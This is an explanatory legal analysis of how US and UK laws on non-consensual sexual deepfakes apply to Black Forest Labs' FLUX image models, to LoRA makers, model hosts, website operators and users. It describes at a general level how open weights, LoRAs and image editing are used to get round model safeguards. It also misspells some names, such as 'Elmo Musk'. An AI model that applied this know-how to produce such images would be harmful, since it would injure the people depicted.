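# Black Forest Labs' FLUX models and US and UK law on sexual deepfakes

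## FLUX models and the people who handle them

FLUX is a family of AI models that generate and edit images from written instructions. Black Forest Labs, a company based in Germany and the United States, released the first in August 2024 and the most recent in December 2026. Some are available only through the company's own servers or to businesses that buy a licence. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter without the company's knowledge.

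Designers and retailers use image models for product shots and illustrations. Other people use them to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered images that show an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act. A sexual deepfake made or shared without that person's consent is one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that also covers real photographs.

The United States and the United Kingdom have responded to sexual deepfakes with new offences and duties on online services. Applying these laws to FLUX is harder than it sounds, because several people other than Black Forest Labs may have been involved in making and sharing an image, each doing only part of the work.

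### The company and its releases

The founders of Black Forest Labs previously worked on Stable Diffusion, the image model that Stability AI released for free download in 2022, as heise online noted in *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a Black Forest Labs post about misuse, credits the company's founding team with three of the four most popular open-weight models on the repository Hugging Face, and with more than 400 million downloads.

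In a speech to G7 leaders in June 2026, published in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), chief executive Robin Rombach said the lab had 90 people on both sides of the Atlantic. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that by October it had 100, split between Freiburg and San Francisco, and puts its total funding at more than $450 million.

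The documents name two legal entities. Black Forest Labs' *Imprint (Impressum)*, the ownership notice on its website, lists BFL GmbH, with an address in Freiburg and an entry in the Munich commercial register. Black Forest Labs Inc. licenses the downloadable models. Its name appears at the top of both the original licence, preserved as ScanCode LicenseDB's *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, and a later one, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*. A business directory, Europe Alternatives' *Black Forest Labs*, places the Inc. in Delaware, though a register extract would be better evidence. None of these documents shows which entity trains the models, which a claimant or prosecutor would want to know.

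| Release | Date | Parameters | Public download? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | Undisclosed | No | Proprietary, paid access |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Yes | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | 2025 | 12 billion | Yes | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | Yes, gated | Non-commercial |
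| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | Yes | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | Yes | FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | Not stated at release | None announced | Paid access, or weights licensed to companies |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. DeepLearning.AI's *Out of the Black Forest* describes FLUX.1 [schnell] as fully open under this licence, and Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) lists the same licence for the smallest FLUX.2 model. The non-commercial licences allow free personal and research use, but businesses have to pay. For the Kontext model, The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs opens its AI image model FLUX.1 context [dev]* reported commercial prices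 from $999 a month.

The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) lists FLUX.2 [dev] as a gated model on Hugging Face, which in practice means only that a user must accept conditions before downloading it. FLUX 3 Image Klein came out under its own new licence, and Black Forest Labs sells separate commercial licences to businesses that want to run it themselves. The company's list of open-weight models leaves out FLUX 3 Image and FLUX 3 Video, which customers use through its servers or under a commercial licence for the weights. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for the newest model, with access through the company's servers and FLUX weights available to companies under licence.

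### Open weights, LoRAs and image editing

A FLUX model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided at each step by a text instruction. Everything the model has learned about how pictures look is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are several billion numbers in a file, so anyone who has the file has the model. The generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein takes up 5.6 gigabytes in its compact form, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that one build runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. Making a picture takes under nine seconds on one NVIDIA gaming card.

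The developer has no part in that process. The prompt and the result stay on the user's machine. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it cannot withdraw every copy if someone finds a weakness after release.

Users can also change what a downloaded model can generate. They can do this without full retraining by using a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small add-on file that adds a new person, style or kind of content to an existing model. One layer of a model is roughly a grid of numbers, W. Full retraining adjusts every number in W. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the layer becomes W + BA, where B is a tall, thin grid and A is a short, wide one. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. A B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows together hold 96,000, about 1% as many. This makes the LoRA file small enough to share easily, and training it takes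 far less memory than full retraining.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found published guidance that 20 to 30 pictures were needed to train a FLUX LoRA of a particular person, and a tutorial that advertised a training time of 15 minutes. The tutorial called for 24 gigabytes of memory, which high-end consumer hardware had at the time, so a hobbyist could do it, but not everyone with a laptop could.

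Image-to-image editing removes most of the work of depicting a private individual. A model that generates only from text can't reproduce the person's likeness until somebody gathers pictures of them and trains a LoRA. An editing model needs only one photograph, such as one from a staff page or a holiday album. It keeps the face, pose and room, and changes whatever the user specifies.

The turning point for FLUX came in 2025, when Black Forest Labs released the Kontext weights and said that all capable generative image editors had been proprietary until then. FLUX 3 Image Klein also edits images, and accepts up to ten reference images. Some legitimate uses are similar to the abusive one. The selling points of FLUX 3.1 Image include virtual try-on for shoppers and changing a person's outfit while leaving the rest of the photograph intact. Undressing someone in a photograph is the same kind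 of edit with a different result. Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic material out of its training data and trains its models to resist requests to undress people, which is one reason someone who wants to make sexual deepfakes might want a LoRA that restores the missing content.

### One picture, six parties

In a hypothetical case, Black Forest Labs, the developer, releases the weights of an editing model. A stranger trains a LoRA that makes the model undress people in photographs. The stranger uploads the LoRA to a host, a service such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores models for others to download or runs them in the browser. An operator downloads the model and the LoRA, installs both on a rented server and opens a website that charges for each picture. The website is a nudification tool, meaning any website, app, program or model that turns a picture of a clothed person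 into a sexual deepfake. A user uploads a colleague's photograph, pays, and posts the result on a social platform, which distributes it to all their coworkers.

No case of this kind against Black Forest Labs has come to light. The six parties in the example know very different things. The developer knows that people misuse image models but has never heard of this website. The LoRA's maker knows what the file is for but has no particular victim in mind. The host can read the file's title and description and view its sample images. The operator's server receives the photographs and prompts, whether or not the operator looks at them. Only the user knows who the colleague is and that the colleague never agreed. The social platform receives the finished picture and may be unable to tell whether it is real.

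Actual supply chains are messier. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) maps one for open-weight video models that includes a loop, in which people modify a model and upload the new version, and others then modify that. Some users download the files and do everything on their own computers instead of using a website, so only the developer, the host and the user are involved before the picture reaches anyone else. Kamachee and colleagues identify developers and distribution platforms as the bottlenecks because a few models and a few hosts supply many modifiers and apps.

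If the user instead sends the same photograph and request to Black Forest Labs' own hosted service, they need an account and credits, which could help identify them. The company receives the prompt and photograph before generating an image, so it can refuse the request, or it can check the output and withhold it. Black Forest Labs reports that it filters sexual content on its hosted services, attaches metadata that marks images as AI-generated, and may ban users who break its rules. The filters may still fail.

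Some arrangements fall between these two. A website operator may pay to send its customers' requests through Black Forest Labs' servers, so the company sees the requests but perhaps not the people behind them. When a business licenses the weights and runs them on its own machines, Black Forest Labs knows who its customer is but does not see the prompts.

### What is known about FLUX and sexual deepfakes

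The best evidence specific to FLUX is the Oxford study. Hawkins and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Civitai for downloadable variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, excluded those with very few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Of the 4,358 FLUX variants, 1,271 (29%) were made to produce images of an identifiable person, and 97% of those depicted women. Users had downloaded the ones on Civitai more than 720,000 times.

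Hawkins and colleagues use "deepfake" for any realistic likeness of a real person, so most of that is not direct evidence of sexual deepfakes. A LoRA of a singer can produce a concert photograph as readily as a sexual one. Only 130 FLUX variants also looked sexual from their titles, and all of these depicted women who appear in adult content. More could well have been made for sexual use, since Civitai bans sexual images of real people and uploaders therefore have a reason to avoid sexual titles. The researchers generated no images for ethical reasons, so they inferred purpose from names and descriptions.

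The equivalent share for Stable Diffusion was 7%, but the search method makes it doubtful that FLUX attracts this use four times as strongly. The search found only variants with the model family's name in the title, and on Civitai fewer than 1,900 of those depicted real people. A separate search of the site by its "Celebrity" tag, across all model families, found 34,439. Uploaders may simply have written "Flux" in their titles more often, to distinguish the new model from the old one.

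Uploads of models depicting celebrities to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out, and by December 44% of the new FLUX LoRAs there depicted identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues think the release made such models better and cheaper to produce. The timing supports this but doesn't establish it on its own.

The Oxford researchers' data stop in December 2024, before the Kontext weights came out. Someone who edits a photograph with Kontext does not need a LoRA of the person in it, so the number of such LoRAs could fall while the number of sexual deepfakes rose. Nobody has a count of the deepfakes themselves, and the researchers point out that repository data cannot provide one because people generate the images on their own machines.

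Much of the other evidence concerns open image models or generative AI in general. Kamachee and colleagues name Stable Diffusion and FLUX as the principal image models behind realistic sexual deepfakes, but their own measurements are of video models. They also cite 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery in September 2023, nearly a year before FLUX existed. The main US clearing house for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The 2024 total includes material such as grooming guides and does not count FLUX separately.

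### Grok and FLUX.1

FLUX first reached a mass audience through Grok, the chatbot from Elmo Musk's company xAI. Grok began generating images in August 2024 through a partnership with Black Forest Labs, and Fortune (2024) remarked on how few guardrails the product had. The pictures that drew attention showed Elmo, Mickey Mouse and Pikachu with guns (Metz, 2024), rather than sexual content. In the terms of the six-party case, xAI was the operator and FLUX.1 was the underlying model.

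In December 2024 xAI announced Aurora, its own image model, for use in Grok, which had previously used FLUX.1. The undressing images that spread across X in the winter of 2025–26, about a year later, came from Grok's newer image tools. xAI's models almost certainly generated them, and the earlier partnership is no reason to attribute them to Black Forest Labs.

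## US law: who is liable when FLUX is used for a sexual deepfake

Federal law on sexual deepfakes deals mainly with publishing them. A few states have also legislated about the tools used to make them. There is no reported case against Black Forest Labs, so the wording of these laws is the only guide to how they would apply to the company.

### The crime of publishing a digital forgery

The main federal statute is U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. It contains a new crime and, separately, a duty on platforms to remove images. The crime concerns a digital forgery, the Act's term for an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with software, and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Where the victim is an adult, a person commits the crime by knowingly publishing a digital forgery through an online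 service if all of these are true:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine, or both. A court must also order restitution and the forfeiture of personal property used in the crime, which in a FLUX case could include the computer and its graphics card. Consenting to the making of an image does not count as consenting to its publication.

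For a victim under 18, the prosecution has less to prove. It must show intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire, and the maximum sentence rises to three years. This crime doesn't cover images that qualify as child pornography, which fall under older, harsher laws. Threatening to publish a digital forgery in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

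Someone who uses FLUX at home to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph and shows it to nobody has not committed this crime, but would commit it by threatening to post the picture. The Act doesn't define "publish", so sending the picture privately to one friend is less clearly covered than posting it on a social platform. The UK has made creating such a picture an offence in itself.

The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025), read the Act's criminal provisions as aimed at users who post images rather than at platforms. The provisions fit a developer such as Black Forest Labs even less well, because it publishes model weights and the crime requires an "intimate visual depiction". But Congress took that term from a 2022 statute on civil suits, which relies on a definition in child-pornography law that includes stored data capable of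 conversion into a visual image. A prosecutor could argue that weights are such data.

The argument that a model is itself a depiction is weak for a base model. An ordinary image file always converts into the same picture, but FLUX's weights produce a picture only when a user supplies an instruction and the software supplies random noise. They can then yield any of an enormous number of pictures, hardly any of which show an identifiable person naked. The argument is stronger for a LoRA trained on sexual images of one woman, because most of what it produces may depict her. Still, no picture exists until someone generates it, so the court would have to accept that the ability to make a depiction is itself a depiction. The sample images on the LoRA's download page are already pictures, so posting them could be the crime.

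### Removal within 48 hours

Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the removal duty, which has applied since 19 May 2026. The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for them, must make the request in writing and include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. That wording doesn't clearly require it to look for cropped or slightly altered versions.

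The duty falls on covered platforms. These are websites, online services or apps that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or publish, curate, host or make available NCII in the regular course of their business. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are most sites that consist mainly of material chosen by their owners.

A social network plainly qualifies. A model host with a public gallery, such as Civitai, very probably does too, because its users post pictures as well as models. A host that stored only weights would be harder to classify. Model files are user-generated, but the Act's examples of user-generated content (messages, videos, images, games and audio files) don't include them, though the list is not exhaustive. The classification may matter little, however, because a person can demand removal only of an intimate visual depiction.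 If a LoRA is not one, the host has no federal duty to delete it, even when it must delete the sample picture displayed beside it.

Black Forest Labs' own service is probably not a covered platform, because it returns pictures to the customers who asked for them and is not primarily a forum, and the company does not trade in NCII. A nudification website has a weaker argument that it is not covered, because its business is making such images available. Even so, a victim must be able to point to the image, and cannot find it if the website shows each picture only to the customer who requested it.

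The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. On the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) warned of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation and advised platforms to give each request a tracking number. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In September it was still asking the public for reports in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

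Some lawyers object that the duty will lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepted that NCII is a serious harm but called the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's incentives support part of that objection. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful picture but is immune from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so a host that receives a doubtful request about an image in its gallery has a strong incentive to delete it. The Act provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to object.

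### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, application, software, program or other service from letting a user "access, download, or use" it to nudify an image, or from nudifying one on the user's behalf. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that person. The law also bans advertising such tools.

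The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. According to TechSpot, xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could face $50 billion in penalties.

The law applies whether or not the image is published, so it covers private images that the federal crime does not. It has no knowledge requirement. It also applies regardless of consent, so a service breaks the law by letting an adult nudify a photograph of themselves.

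For open-weight models, the important provisions are the word "download" and the exemption for tools that require a user's "technical skill". The definition requires "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in directing, shaping or controlling the output. Installing a program doesn't shape its output, so a court could hold that the skill needed to set up drivers and Python packages doesn't count toward the exemption.

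The case for the exemption is strongest for raw FLUX weights, because Black Forest Labs builds in safeguards against this use. A user who has to gather images, train a LoRA and adjust it until the results look real is exercising skill over the output. The case is weaker if ordinary prompts can defeat the safeguards, or if the user can rely on a LoRA that someone else has already trained. The statute doesn't settle whether a court should judge the weights as released or together with publicly available add-ons.

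A ready-made undressing LoRA is in a weaker legal position because its maker has supplied the skill. The user loads it and types a short prompt, so the skill still needed is mostly installation. A one-click website requires no skill at all and is the case the legislature had in mind.

Black Forest Labs might also argue that it no longer controls a downloaded copy, although the law applies to someone who "owns or controls" software and the company holds the rights in its models. It might also contest jurisdiction. The law gives Minnesota courts jurisdiction whenever the plaintiff lives in the state, but the Constitution separately limits when a court may hear a claim against a company from outside the state.

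### xAI v. Ellison

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its central argument is that the law restricts speech because of its content, and restricts far too much of it, in breach of the First Amendment. xAI says it already forbids users to undress real people. As The Next Web reported in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, its lawyer told the court that the law lacks exceptions for consent, art and parody, and suggested that the state could focus on consent and distribution instead, or protect platforms that act in good faith. One of xAI's examples, which Gizmodo described, was an AI image of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

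The Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August that took no position on the injunction but criticised Minnesota's law along similar lines. Federal law requires knowledge, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, applies only when there was no consent. Minnesota's law has none of these limits. The department added that the Minnesota law's borrowed definition of "intimate part" could cover an AI picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

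The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), replied that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says with it. The office cited rulings that treated code for 3D-printed guns and software for breaking copy protection as functional. It also argued that laws on distribution come too late, because the injury occurs when the image is made and more than half of victims don't know who made it. In its complaint, xAI had listed 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in 2026.

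The state's answers on consent and satire are less convincing. The state argued in its brief that adults who want nude pictures of themselves can take them, which concedes that the law forbids making them with AI. On satire, it argued that parody is exempt because nobody would mistake it for a real image, but also that a picture of a shirtless politician is acceptable only if someone makes it without an automatic tool, for example in Photoshop. But Photoshop now has AI editing features, and neither argument would protect a realistic satirical image made with an automatic tool.

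The state argued in its brief that the burden on speech is small because xAI can selectively switch off the offending feature. That argument would fit Black Forest Labs much less well, because the company can switch off a feature on its servers but not in a file that thousands of people already have. For open weights, compliance might mean withholding a whole model from Minnesotans, even for lawful uses, which would strengthen a First Amendment challenge.

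Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*). He also thought that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. He left the First Amendment question for later (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*), and then declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

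On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Carmenaty (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The lack of explanation matters because in February the same court had upheld a refusal to block another Minnesota deepfake law on the ground that the challengers had delayed, in an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges may have found xAI's free-speech claim stronger, or its delay more excusable.

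Companies other than xAI would be unwise to assume that the order suspends the law for them. News reports, including MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), described the law as on hold, but xAI had originally asked only for a bar on enforcement "against xAI", according to the July *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* also discourages federal courts from giving relief to people who haven't sued. And since Ellison is the only defendant, the injunction does not obviously stop a victim from bringing a private claim.

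### Other states and federal pre-emption

California and Texas can also hold people other than the poster of an image liable, but liability depends on knowledge, recklessness or purpose. California's AB 621, enacted in 2025, lets victims sue those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. A supplier to a service whose main purpose is making such images is presumed liable if it receives evidence of what the service does and keeps supplying it. That could matter to Black Forest Labs if a nudification website were buying access to its servers. The presumption fits downloaded weights less well, because the company has no continuing service to cut off.

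Texas enacted several measures the same year, including SB 441, which creates civil liability for those who operate nudification services and those who knowingly assist them. The state's general AI statute, HB 149, bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. An undressing LoRA might meet that test, but a general image model would not, because its users include retailers and illustrators.

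Federal pre-emption, where national law displaces state law, could remove some of these differences. In its filing in the xAI case, the Justice Department cited executive orders calling for one national standard on AI instead of "50 discordant state ones", and the Trump administration has pressed for legislation to set such a standard. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not support pre-emption either, since its criminal provisions expressly leave other relevant laws in place.

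### Section 230

Section 230 generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It does not block federal prosecutions, and it specifically preserves the part of the Communications Act that contains the new crime. It is also unlikely to defeat the removal duty, which would cover almost nothing if platforms were immune for images posted by others.

Section 230 mainly affects state claims, and Minnesota's law expressly leaves it intact. A host sued for offering an undressing LoRA that someone else uploaded would argue that Section 230 usually blocks claims over other people's uploads. The plaintiff would reply that the claim concerns a dangerous product, not a publication. The host's position is weaker if it lets users run the LoRA on its website, because its own computers then help make the picture.

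Black Forest Labs could not use that defence as easily, because the weights are its own work. It could still argue that the unlawful part of the image came from the user's photograph and prompt, or from the LoRA, but how far Section 230 protects generative AI output remains contested.

### The six parties under US law

Of the six, only the user clearly commits the federal crime in the case of the colleague's photograph. The table is for an adult colleague living in Minnesota and does not account for the October injunction.

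| Party | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Black Forest Labs) | Publishes weights, not an intimate image; probably no liability | Arguable; depends on "technical skill" and on ownership or control |
| LoRA's maker | Liable for sample images of real people; probably not for the file | Exposed, with a weak claim to the exemption |
| Host | Must remove reported images if it is a covered platform; probably need not remove the LoRA | Exposed on the wording, but with a Section 230 defence |
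| Operator of the website | May not have "published" the picture by returning it to one customer | Clearly liable |
| User | Commits the crime by posting the picture | Not the law's target |
| Social platform | Must remove the picture within 48 hours of a valid request | Not liable merely for displaying it |

Federal law also punishes people who help someone else commit a crime and intend the crime to happen. That might apply to an operator who encourages customers to humiliate people they know. It is very unlikely to apply to a developer who knows only that some strangers will misuse a general-purpose model.

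The colleague can report the picture to the platform at once, but compensation is harder to get because the user may have no money and the website's operator may be anonymous or abroad. Another federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue those who make or share them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, and it then needed a vote in the House.

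## UK law: making the image and supplying the tool

In England and Wales, making a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent is a crime even if the maker shows it to nobody. Making or supplying a tool for that use is a separate crime with a longer maximum sentence. Both offences took effect in 2026. The creation offence plainly covers people who use FLUX to make such images, but whether the tool offence covers FLUX itself is debatable.

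### Creating an image, or asking for one

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66E makes it an offence to intentionally create a purported intimate image of an adult who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that they do. In the statute, a "purported intimate image" means an image that appears to be a photograph or film of someone in an intimate state but is not a genuine one. Nudity, sexual acts and being covered only by underwear all count as intimate.

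The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant had a sexual motive, intended to cause distress, or shared the image. Someone who uses FLUX at home to make a colleague appear naked in a photograph therefore commits the offence as soon as the image exists, even if they delete it a minute later.

Consent can be general or specific to one image. Whether a belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including anything the creator did to check. A reasonable excuse is also a defence if the defendant can prove it. The Act does not define the phrase, but ministers must review within two years how the defence is working. The offence does not cover retouching a real nude photograph unless the edit exposes something new or adds another person. Images that appear to show someone under 18 fall under older, harsher laws.

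Only magistrates can try the offence, and the maximum penalty is currently six months in prison, a fine, or both. English law does not generally punish attempts at offences that only magistrates can try, so a user who tries to make an intimate image with FLUX but gets only a clothed picture has probably committed no crime. Prosecutors must bring a case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence.

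A court can also take the image from the offender, along with any phone, laptop or hard drive that holds it. Courts rarely used this power under earlier image-abuse laws. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), the Conservative peer Baroness Owen cited research on 98 such offences that came before magistrates over six months, only three of which led to an order of this kind.

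Section 66F makes it an offence to ask for a purported intimate image without the consent of the person it would show. The request can go to one person or to the public at large. Accepting an offer also counts as a request, so paying a nudification website for a picture would probably qualify. The offence applies even if nobody produces the image, and wherever in the world the recipient is.

Parliament passed both offences in 2025, and ministers hurried to bring them into force after the scandal over Grok being used to undress people in images. A justice minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January, and the offences took effect on 6 February. Sharing such images was already a crime under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. PHB's *UK Online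 Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) confirms that this includes deepfakes.

### Making or supplying a generator

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, added the tool offence to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* as section 66I. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a thing "for use as a generator ...". The thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers model weights, a LoRA and a website. The thing only has to facilitate the creation of such images, so a LoRA can qualify even though it does nothing without a base model.

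A thing counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. In their *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), the Home Office and Ministry of Justice describe this as a strict liability offence. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made or supplied the thing and that the reasonable-person test is met, but not that the defendant knew or intended what it was for.

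A defendant has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the thing from being used to make these images without the consent of the person shown. The two departments justify reversing the burden of proof by saying that a supplier knows what precautions it took. Separate defences protect crime investigators, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but section 66J contains no general defence for safety researchers. A company that trained an undressing LoRA to test its own safeguards would have to argue that the LoRA was for testing, or that keeping it locked away amounted to taking all reasonable steps.

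The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a fine, or both. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. According to Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), another part of the Act allows the prosecution of a company for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority.

### Does the offence cover FLUX itself?

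Someone who makes an undressing LoRA clearly commits the offence, even without uploading it, because the LoRA's only evident use is the one Parliament prohibited. Downloading the LoRA is not in itself an offence. The Conservative peer Baroness Bertin proposed a ban on possessing such software, but the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, argued that the creation offence already covered its use. A user who loads the LoRA into FLUX might still be "adapting" the model, since the combination can do something that the original does not readily do.

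Other LoRAs are harder to classify. One that helps FLUX generate nude fictional characters is not obviously for making images of real people, but it could be used with an editing model to alter a photograph of a real person. A LoRA of a singer's face, trained on concert pictures, has many innocent uses. In both cases a court would probably look at the file's name, description and sample images.

A website that offers to undress people is as clear a case as the LoRA. If a website offers general FLUX editing, whether the offence applies depends on how the operator presents the site and which edits it allows. An operator who advertises clothing removal as one of twenty features could not use the other nineteen as a defence, because Levitt told peers that the offence applies "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose".

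That remark is also the starting point for a broad reading, under which the offence covers general-purpose models. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says that the offence would capture "all intimate image generators", including AI models, whether people used them with or without consent. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* refers to tools that "can generate" such images, which is a test of capability. A prosecutor could add that everyone in the industry knows that people use open-weight image models to make them.

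On the narrow reading, the statute covers a tool only if someone makes or supplies it *for* this use, not merely because it is capable of it. A reasonable person would say that Black Forest Labs supplies FLUX for illustration, product shots and photo editing. Even the minister, in the remark about primary purpose, assumed that making intimate images would be one of the tool's purposes. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who wanted a wider offence, read it narrowly and objected that it would miss "any old piece of software" whose makers had not bothered with protections. Bertin believed it would not have covered Grok.

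Levitt did not tell either of them that they had misread the offence. She replied to Kidron that the criminal law rarely punishes accidents and that regulation may be the better tool. That is hard to reconcile with her department's description of the offence as strict liability. English courts consult ministers' statements only when a statute is ambiguous and the statement is clear, and these statements support both readings.

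The narrow reading is more persuasive for FLUX as released, because it gives effect to the words "for use as" and Parliament is unlikely to have put the supplier of every capable image model under suspicion of a crime without saying so. The reading is weaker if a developer learns that trivial prompts defeat its safeguards and keeps supplying the same file, because that knowledge becomes one of the circumstances that a reasonable person would consider.

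If a court preferred the broad reading, Black Forest Labs would need the defence, and its data filtering and safety training would be the obvious evidence. But the defence requires "all" reasonable steps, and a prosecutor could argue that keeping the weights private was one of them, since the company already does this with some of its models. The company could answer that withholding a model from everyone is a decision not to supply it, and that Parliament provided the defence for people who do supply. Having released the weights before 29 June 2026 would not help, because someone who still offers them for download is still offering to supply them.

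### Hosts and what they know

Section 66K(5) protects any provider of an internet service that stores other people's files, so Hugging Face and Civitai could both rely on it. A host commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know at the time that the upload was or contained a generator, and it promptly removes or disables the file once it knows. The Act does not define "promptly". A victim's complaint that names a particular LoRA would probably give the host the necessary knowledge, but a general awareness that some uploads are abusive probably would not.

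This can discourage hosts from reviewing uploads. A host that reviews every upload before publication may know about an undressing LoRA from the start, and loses the protection if it then publishes the LoRA, whereas a host that reviews nothing keeps the protection until somebody complains. The protection also covers only storage, and a host that runs the LoRA in the browser for its users is supplying a service of its own.

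The host rules also support the narrow reading of the main offence. If FLUX were a generator in the statutory sense, Hugging Face, which knows what image models can do, would have to delete FLUX and most competing models.

### Developers outside the UK

The creation and tool offences are part of the law of England and Wales, not of Scotland or Northern Ireland. Parliament extended the tool offence's reach through section 72 of the 2003 Act, which lets English courts try certain sexual offences that UK nationals commit abroad. "UK national" here includes companies and associations formed under UK law, so a British company can't avoid the offence by moving its servers or staff abroad.

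Neither Black Forest Labs entity named in the company's documents is British, so section 72 does not apply to the company. On the broad reading, it could apply to a British employee who helped make a model in Freiburg, though such a prosecution seems very unlikely.

It is harder to say whether a foreign developer supplies the weights in England when somebody there downloads them. If so, the act takes place in England and prosecutors do not need section 72. Supply might happen where the recipient gets the file, or it might be complete once the developer uploads the file to a host abroad. The Act does not specify which. Bertin warned that the offence would miss software made overseas. Levitt accepted that this was a drawback of using the criminal law and said that regulation has a much wider reach. Even if an English court accepted jurisdiction, it would still need to get the foreign defendant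 before it.

### The Online Safety Act

The regulation she had in mind is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. The Act applies to foreign services with a significant number of UK users. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to restrict access to a service. The main duties fall on search engines and on user-to-user services, where people encounter content that others have uploaded. Civitai's gallery fits that description well, and public pages where users share models probably do too.

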